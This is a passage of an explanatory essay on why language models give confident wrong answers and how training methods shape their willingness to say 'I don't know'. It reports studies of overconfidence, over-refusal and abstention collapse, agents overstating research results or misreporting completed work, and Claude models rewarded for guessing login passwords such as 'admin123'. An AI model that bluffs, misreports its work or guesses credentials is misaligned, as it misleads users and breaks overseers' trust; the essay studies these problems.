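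Reward models of this kind usually treat a difference of d between two scores as a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)) that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring reply. The gap of 5.89 between plain and hesitant openings would then correspond to a probability of 99.7%. Real raters were far less consistent. In the data behind the reward model, hesitant phrases appeared in 5.02% of the replies that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. The reward model seems to have greatly exaggerated the raters' slight dislike of hesitant phrases, though unfinished sentences are an unusual input for it.

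Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected replies, so the raters disliked expressions of doubt but did not prefer expressions of certainty. A model that stops hedging can still mislead people, because it will sound sure of itself even without emphatic phrases. In a separate experiment by Zhou and colleagues, users relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

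The counts of phrases can't rule out that hesitant replies were worse in other ways. To address this, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) checked the facts themselves in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They used hidden instructions to make models write assertively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to look for factual errors. The crowdworkers missed errors, especially in assertive replies. The cautious replies contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, partly because they were shorter, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more.

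Hosking and colleagues had raters score the overall quality of replies. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score more than any other fault, while factual errors lowered it much less. A model trained on such scores would learn that a false answer scores better than none. But the tasks were writing summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, which a model seldom has good reason to refuse. Raters might be more forgiving of "I don't know" when a question has no answer.

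*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested gave higher scores to replies with high stated confidence, though the size of this bias varied. It also found that language models trained with RLHF consistently overstated their confidence.

### One model at successive stages

If imitation causes bluffing, base models should already bluff freely, whereas if reward causes it, bluffing should increase during preference training and reinforcement learning.

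Base models do make up answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 trivia questions to several models. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B got about 45% of them wrong, but it gave nearly all its wrong answers a low probability. Huang and colleagues focused on confident errors, which they defined as wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. They counted these errors at each stage of Tülu 3, a series of models that the Allen Institute built from Llama-3.1-8B. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

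| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% (63) | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% (258) | 8% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 21.29% | 2.79% (621) | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% (852) | 13% |

A calibrated model should be wrong on at most 5% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence. Only the base model meets that standard. The answers were about three tokens long at every training stage, so their length doesn't explain the change.

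The reward account predicts the increases in the last two rows. However, the largest proportional increase, about fourfold, came with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model by imitation. A second series, built from Mistral-7B, fits the reward account better. Its fine-tuned version wrote longer replies, so Huang and colleagues also counted errors above a lower threshold of 80%. Fine-tuning raised these only from 1,341 to 1,473. Preference training then raised errors above the original threshold from 13 to 655. This agrees with Nakkiran and colleagues' calibration results for Mistral-7B.

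Huang and colleagues report 38 confident errors for the Llama base model in one comparison and 63 for the same model in another, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

Huang and colleagues also found that when the chat version of Mistral-7B made a confident error, it repeated the same false answer in about 68% of further answers. Regenerating an answer is therefore a less reliable way to catch invention in such a model, because the model can keep repeating an answer it never learned as a fact.

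### What the models say at each stage

A model can give an answer a low probability without admitting ignorance, so what it writes also matters. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Others leave out something essential, as when an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. A model passes if it points out the problem, asks for the missing detail or says that it doesn't know. Another model judged the replies and agreed with human judges 88% of the time.

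Kirichenko and colleagues tested the same Tülu 3 series. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training made the models decline to answer most kinds of unanswerable question more often, and RLVR then made them decline less often. The 70-billion-parameter versions showed the same pattern.

So during the two middle stages, the model became better at declining unanswerable questions, while its wrong answers to trivia questions became more confident. Both can happen because a model can learn that certain kinds of question call for a refusal without learning to recognise when it lacks an ordinary fact. The model may also have become better at declining partly because Tülu's training data included examples from one of the datasets in the test.

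Questions with missing details were an exception. Tülu's willingness to decline these fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before any training by reward, so here the evidence favours imitation as the cause. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contained few such questions, much as the models in the missing-image case had learned only from examples where the image was present. Of all the questions in the test, these are the most like being lost, since the model has to notice that it lacks something it needs.

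Zhou and colleagues found that human feedback had a clearer effect in older models. They prompted versions of GPT-3 to express their certainty in words. The base and fine-tuned versions used more hesitant phrases than emphatic ones, while the RLHF version did the opposite. The base model's hesitation may not have matched how often it was right, but RLHF evidently changed the wording of the answers.

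### The same problems, with and without reward

Successive training stages differ in both data and method, so it is hard to tell which one caused a change in the model. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, largely avoided this problem by training copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of maths problems. One copy learned to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions, while another received a reward for each correct final answer.

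They first measured each model's confidence before it wrote anything, by how strongly it favoured certain tokens as its first. They then checked whether this confidence predicted which problems the model would solve. The AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance, was 0.594 for the original model, 0.526 after imitation and 0.320 after reward training. The reward-trained model therefore tended to be more confident about the problems it went on to get wrong. This could make it worse at declining problems at the outset, though its first token may reflect how it habitually starts a solution more than any judgement of difficulty.

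After the models had written their solutions, the reward-trained model's confidence was more useful than the imitation-trained model's. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. When they counted only the 10% of solutions with the highest confidence, the reward-trained model's accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.8%, while the imitation-trained model's fell from 59.8% to 54.4%. The reward-trained model still had a signal of its own errors, but the signal became useful only after it had written a solution. The model could still have withdrawn its answer at that point, but nothing in the training rewarded it for doing so.

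### Doubts that don't reach the answer

In AbstentionBench, reasoning models were worse than the models they came from at declining unanswerable questions, by 24% on average. Kirichenko and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version called DeepSeek R1 Distill, and a Qwen model with a version called s1.1. Both versions had learned to reason by imitating reasoning written by other models rather than from rewards, so the result isn't evidence about the effect of reward training.

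The effects of imitation and reward are hard to separate here. DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the solutions for the Llama model, learned to reason by reinforcement learning. Its habits could have passed to the Llama model by imitation, much as Gemini's doubts about the date passed to another model through its replies. RLVR's effect on Tülu is therefore better evidence against reward training than the 24% figure.

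When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the number of tokens s1.1 could write before answering from 512 to 4,096, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but it declined unanswerable ones no more often, and sometimes less. Its reasoning often expressed doubt, but it gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have some internal representation of whether a problem can be solved, but don't report when it can't.

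People who work through a problem and find that a number is missing usually say so at the end, so imitation of people doesn't explain very well why models drop their doubts. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the rewards favour definite answers. A program that checks only the final answer gives no credit for doubts, so training a model with it, or training a model to copy one that was, does little to encourage the model to repeat its doubts at the end.

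## Can models be trained to say that they do not know or are confused?

A grader can make doubts worth reporting by taking marks off for wrong answers, as India's JEE entrance exam does and the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues propose the same for language models. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is:

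p · 1 − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the model's confidence p is above the threshold t.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should decline. A random guess at a stranger's birthday loses almost 3 points on average. With t = 0, wrong answers lose nothing, as in ordinary marking.

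On SimpleQA, this scheme reverses the ranking of the two OpenAI models. With t = 0.5, o4-mini scores 24 − 75 = −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26 = −4, both below the 0 that a model would score by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the threshold t, including in benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench. Otherwise no single model can be best, because the right amount of caution depends on a penalty that isn't stated. Stating the threshold also lets researchers vary t and check whether the model answers fewer questions as t rises, without asking it for a numerical confidence.

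The scheme only works well if the model estimates p reasonably well. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated that it had at least a 50% chance of solving each of 87 mathematical conjectures, and it solved nine. With t = 0.5, it would have attempted all of them and scored −69. A penalty during training might reduce such overconfidence, while a penalty in a test only exposes it.

### Refusals that have to fit the model

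Early attempts relied on imitation. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked LLaMA base models of 3 to 13 billion parameters every question in a training set once. For each question, the training text gave the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not. They then fine-tuned the model in the usual way, to predict this text word by word.

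They scored the models on average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On exam questions, the largest model scored 68.9 out of 100, compared with 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. The smaller models' scores changed by less than three points in most cases. On one set of unfamiliar questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.6, lower than the 78.1 it scored after ordinary fine-tuning.

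The labels are valid only for the model that answered the questions. Suppose a large model can correctly say which county a village is in and a small one can't. If developers train the large model on the small one's labels, it learns to say that it is unsure when it could have answered correctly. If they train the small model on the large one's labels, it learns to make up an answer. The labels also go out of date, because training changes which questions the model can answer.

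Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that doesn't need an answer key to choose the labels. They asked the model each question ten times and labelled the half with the most varied answers "I am unsure". This generally worked slightly better. It trains the model to say when its own answers vary, but it labels half of the questions as unsure however much the model knows.

Training a model to imitate refusals can lead to over-refusal, in which it declines questions it would have answered correctly. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model in the R-Tuning style for comparison. They sampled 256 answers to each factual question and, if none was right, trained the model to answer "I don't know". When given school maths problems, the trained model declined 91.3% and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% right before the training.

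The refusals lost fewer correct answers than they might seem to, because the model would probably have got most of the maths problems wrong anyway. Fine-tuning on the correct answers alone, with no refusals, left it with 16.3% right and 83.7% wrong, apparently because training on bare answers had stopped it from working problems out. A third model, which imitated its own earlier reasoning, including reasoning that ended in "I don't know", declined only 0.9% of the problems and got 79.5% right.

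### Rewarding "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning doesn't need fixed labels, because the reward depends on the answers the model gives at that point in training. Wei and colleagues gave two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the threshold scheme with t = 0.5.

Their training method draws several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know", ordinary marking gives both the same score, so the model learns nothing from the difference. The new scheme gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The group's average is then −0.5, so "I don't know" becomes more likely. In a group with three right answers, one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the average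 is 0.4, so "I don't know" becomes less likely. The model is pushed towards declining only when its wrong answers outnumber its right ones, and that balance shifts as it learns.

Changing the reward for "I don't know" changes the confidence threshold for answering. If that reward is a, answering has the higher expected reward when 2p − 1 > a, or p > (1 + a)/2. The table shows the effect on the Llama model when tested on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with search results included in the prompt.

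| Training | Confidence needed for answering to pay | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Imitated refusals | – | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reward, a = −1 (ordinary marking) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reward, a = −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Reward, a = 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Reward, a = 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

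Compared with ordinary marking, a neutral reward for declining halved the errors and reduced right answers by 3.7 percentage points. Raising the reward to 0.5 made the model decline another 9.7% of the questions. Right answers fell by 6.1 points and wrong ones by 3.6, so about 63% of the answers it gave up would have been right. This is roughly what one would expect if the model had stopped giving answers it held with 50% to 75% confidence, although the results come from separate training runs. The extra refusals would be sensible for questions about drug doses but excessive in a pub quiz.

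The models lost more right answers when they had no search results. Qwen's wrong answers on CRAG fell from 48.1% to 8.7%, but its right answers also fell, from 30.6% to 24.9%. On MuSiQue, a test whose questions require linking several facts, its right answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%. On the school maths problems, however, reward training hardly ever made the model decline questions it could have answered. It declined 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* similarly found that moderate rewards for declining reduced errors without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

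### Rewarding an accurate number

A model that declines also withholds a guess that the user might have found useful. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model always answer and then state its confidence, q. Their reward, known as RLCR, is:

reward = y − (q − y)²

The subtracted term is the Brier score, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with 90% confidence gets 0.99 if right and −0.81 if wrong. A wrong answer with 10% confidence gets −0.01.

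Damani and colleagues prove that, under this reward, an answer with any chance of being right earns more on average, if its confidence is stated honestly, than an absurd answer given with 0% confidence, which never loses anything. If an answer's chance of being right is p, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p². An honest 30% guess earns 0.09 on average, while an absurd answer earns 0. Some other penalties can make the absurd answer the better choice. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than 0.

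Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the prompts and both from another third, so the model often lacked facts it needed. Calibration error on such questions was 0.37 after ordinary reward training and 0.03 after RLCR. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% with ordinary training and 62.1% with RLCR.

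On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 40 points for the base model, 46 after ordinary reward training and 21 after RLCR. Some of the benefit carried over, but a gap of 21 points is still large.

A model trained like this never refuses, so it can't over-refuse, but its users have to pay attention to the number. Recent commercial models can behave in a similar way. In the multiple-choice test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude and Gemini 3 models almost never declined, and expressed doubt by stating lower confidence. Many of the refusals by other models were because they wouldn't reproduce text from copyrighted books, not because they didn't know the answer.

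Training on stated confidence can also stall if the model only uses the same few numbers, because reinforcement learning can't reward a number that the model never tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes training the model by imitation before reinforcement learning. Its method, CalibSFT, derives the confidence to imitate from the model's own sampled attempts and leaves out the reasoning behind wrong attempts. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. As in R-Tuning, imitation helped because the words to imitate depended on what the particular model could do.

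### When declining takes over

A reward for "I don't know" can also teach a model to stop trying. Early in training, many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and refusals. If a refusal earns more than a wrong answer, it scores above average in such a group, so training reinforces it before the model can learn the solution. *KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap". To avoid it, *KARL* first lets the model explore what it can answer, then adjusts its refusals.

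In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 1 point for solving a maths problem, 0.4 for declining and nothing for a wrong answer. With a standard training method, the model ended up declining every training problem. They saw the same collapse in a maze game, where a player could head for a distant goal or a safe square nearby. The player learned to ignore the safe square when its reward was 0.1, and to go only there when its reward was 0.3 or more.

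A model that nearly always declines produces almost no attempts, so training has very little to reinforce and can't easily bring the attempts back. The remedy that Arora and colleagues propose, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with logarithms:

(1 − c) · ln P(right) + c · ln P(not wrong)

Suppose c, the value of declining, is 0.4, and the model's success rate on a problem rises from 1% to 2% while its refusal rate falls by one percentage point. The average reward grows by only 0.006, but the logarithmic formula grows by 0.6 × ln 2, or about 0.42, the same as for a rise from 40% to 80%. Rare successes therefore still strongly influence training.

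Arora and colleagues trained one model at five levels of caution and put a matching instruction in each prompt. The boldest instruction was to attempt an answer even if unsure, and the most cautious was to "avoid guessing". These instructions come close to stating the threshold, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, but in words instead of a number.

On problems from AIME, an American maths competition, Qwen3-4B-Base gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time at the boldest setting and 8.9% at the most cautious, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. These figures imply that at the most cautious setting it declined at least 73% of the problems, and that no more than two thirds of the answers it did give were right, so a user still couldn't rely on them without checking.

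In one experiment, rewarding a model for stopping safely also helped it win more often. Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, in which a player uncovers squares and loses by hitting a mine. With no reward for stopping safely, it won 67.4% of its games and hit a mine in 17.0%. With a reward of c = 0.5, it won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. The model trained without this reward hit more mines late in the game, when it was unlikely to finish and lost nothing by guessing. An agent that is failing at a long task may be in a similar position, but Arora and colleagues did not have the computing power to test coding agents or long tasks.

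### A confession after the answer

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how an OpenAI team that included Manas Joglekar trained the model GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer, on request, with an honest confession. In part of the training, the model earned rewards for its answers in the usual way. In the rest, it answered and then had to list the instructions and aims its answer should have met, say how well it had met them, and point out anything ambiguous. A reward model scored only how complete and accurate this confession was.

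The confession is rewarded separately from the answer, so admitting a bluff does not lower the model's reward. A model can still learn to bluff in its answers, but training does not reward it for keeping up the bluff when asked to confess.

Across five tests of hallucination, the results were:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

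(The four figures add up to 95.3%, and the article doesn't account for the rest.) The model admitted about 93% of its hallucinations. When it confessed to one, there was a 78% chance that it had hallucinated, compared with about 6% when it didn't confess. But it also confessed after about a fifth of its sound answers, which is a kind of over-refusal, since a user who discarded every answer with a confession would lose those too.

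The method worked less well on some other kinds of misbehaviour. When the model had done something wrong, it confessed at least half the time in 11 of the 12 evaluations, but less than half the time in the other one.

A model also can't confess to an error it doesn't know it made. Claude Opus 5 had a record of which files it had opened, so a confession could have corrected its claim to have reviewed them all. Gemini was sure that it was 2024, so it would have had nothing to confess. o3's case falls between the two because it had lost the reasoning behind its prime number, but a request to check its claims against its tools might have been enough to prompt a confession.

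### From unknown facts to an unknown situation

Most of this training uses questions with known answers. A disoriented model has to detect other problems, such as a missing tool, a gap in the conversation or a failed task. Wei, Damani, Arora and their colleagues measured whether caution carried over to other kinds of questions, but they did not remove a model's tools or delete its earlier work to test whether it would report the loss.

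Arora and colleagues ran the closest of these tests on AbstentionBench, which includes questions that leave out an essential detail. They scored their maths-trained model on a combined measure of how many unanswerable questions it declined and how many of its refusals were justified. Its score rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest. An ordinary chat model of the same size scored 0.590. Training on maths problems thus had some effect on how the model handled questions about history and medicine.

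Other evidence suggests that caution doesn't carry over so easily. Ahmed and colleagues found that training models to refuse in general did not stop them from describing images that nobody had sent, but training them on examples with missing images did. Fine-tuning made Tülu better at declining most kinds of unanswerable questions but worse at detecting missing details.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, also suggests that the two abilities are separate. The model was less likely than its predecessors to invent inputs or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Yet it declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. If admitting ignorance were a single skill, these results should have moved in the same direction. The comparison is only suggestive,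 because successive models differ in many ways.

Companies test for some kinds of disorientation. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page about the system card for an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether the model claims to have tools it lacks or makes up the content of missing inputs. In a related test, Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

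Models' reports of their completed work also seem to be getting more accurate. Anthropic searched its training runs for episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. On tasks common to both models, the rate was 0.59% for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's reading of another system card, reports a much larger drop in dishonest summaries of coding work, from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6% for Fable 5.

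These rates are hard to reconcile with the study by Smyth and colleagues, whose agents admitted to unread files in only 20% of incomplete reviews, but the two measures are very different. Anthropic's classifier flags only clear-cut contradictions across a huge variety of training tasks, while Smyth and colleagues chose tasks in which agents were likely to skip something, and counted every file.

Agents still overstate their results on research tasks. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Owen and Bye asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, but their write-ups overstated the results. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but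 it will claim otherwise". An agent in this position has the information it needs in the numbers from its own experiments, but it has to recognise that they amount to a failure.

Training can also teach a model to guess when it lacks information it needs. Anthropic found that some of its training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded attempts to get in anyway, for instance by trying "admin" and "admin123". A quiz that gives no credit for "I don't know" creates the same incentive, although here the guess is an action. An honest agent would have reported that nobody had given it a password. In a later test with other software, Mythos 5.1 and every other released Claude model that Anthropic tried guessed passwords in every run. Anthropic has temporarily removed about half of its computer-use tasks from future training because they rewarded tricks of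 some kind or made them easy.

OpenAI describes a different approach for GPT-6 Astra, in which the model fills in routine gaps from context but asks a focused question when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, it goes ahead on sensible assumptions, except with consequential decisions. A good colleague works this way, though OpenAI gives no error rates. A confabulating model also fills gaps, so the value of this approach depends largely on whether the model tells the user what it assumed.

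### A phrase or a report?

A model could learn to write "I am confused" as a stock phrase that doesn't reflect any internal state. Rewarding a model for declining to answer doesn't rule this out, because it can get the reward just by recognising the kinds of question it usually gets wrong.

OpenAI's confessions are clearly informative, since hallucinations were far more common when the model confessed than when it didn't. But they don't have to involve introspection, because the model may be rereading its answer and judging it as another reader would. That is good enough for many purposes, but it won't reveal faults that can't be detected from the text.

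One way to tell whether a model is reporting its situation or repeating a memorised phrase is to change the situation without changing the question. Damani and colleagues did this for missing information by deleting paragraphs. For missing tools, researchers could ask a model for a random prime number many times, with a code tool available in half of the runs. A useful admission would appear only in the runs without the tool. To test for introspection, researchers would have to change something inside the model, as in the concept-injection experiments. Macar and colleagues used fixed sentences in training, and their results suggest that a memorised phrase can come to depend on an internal state if the training examples connect the two.

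Without such a test, even a model's doubts about itself are hard to interpret. In Anthropic's interviews with Mythos 5.1 about its welfare, the concern the model expressed most often was that its reports about itself might not be valid. It often noted that it might give positive answers only because of its training. This caution is reasonable, but training could have produced it too.

An honest admission can also come with an invented reason. One of the models that Arora and colleagues trained to decline gave up on a counting problem, writing that it was not confident of solving it "within the time allowed". A model trained only on right answers wrote about another problem, "Given the time constraints, I'll guess 1." Competition problems used in training have no time limit, although a cap on the length of a reply might act a little like one. Both models used an excuse that human exam candidates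 use. The reward for declining led the first model to give up instead of guessing, but it depended only on the final answer, so nothing in the training checked whether the excuse was true.
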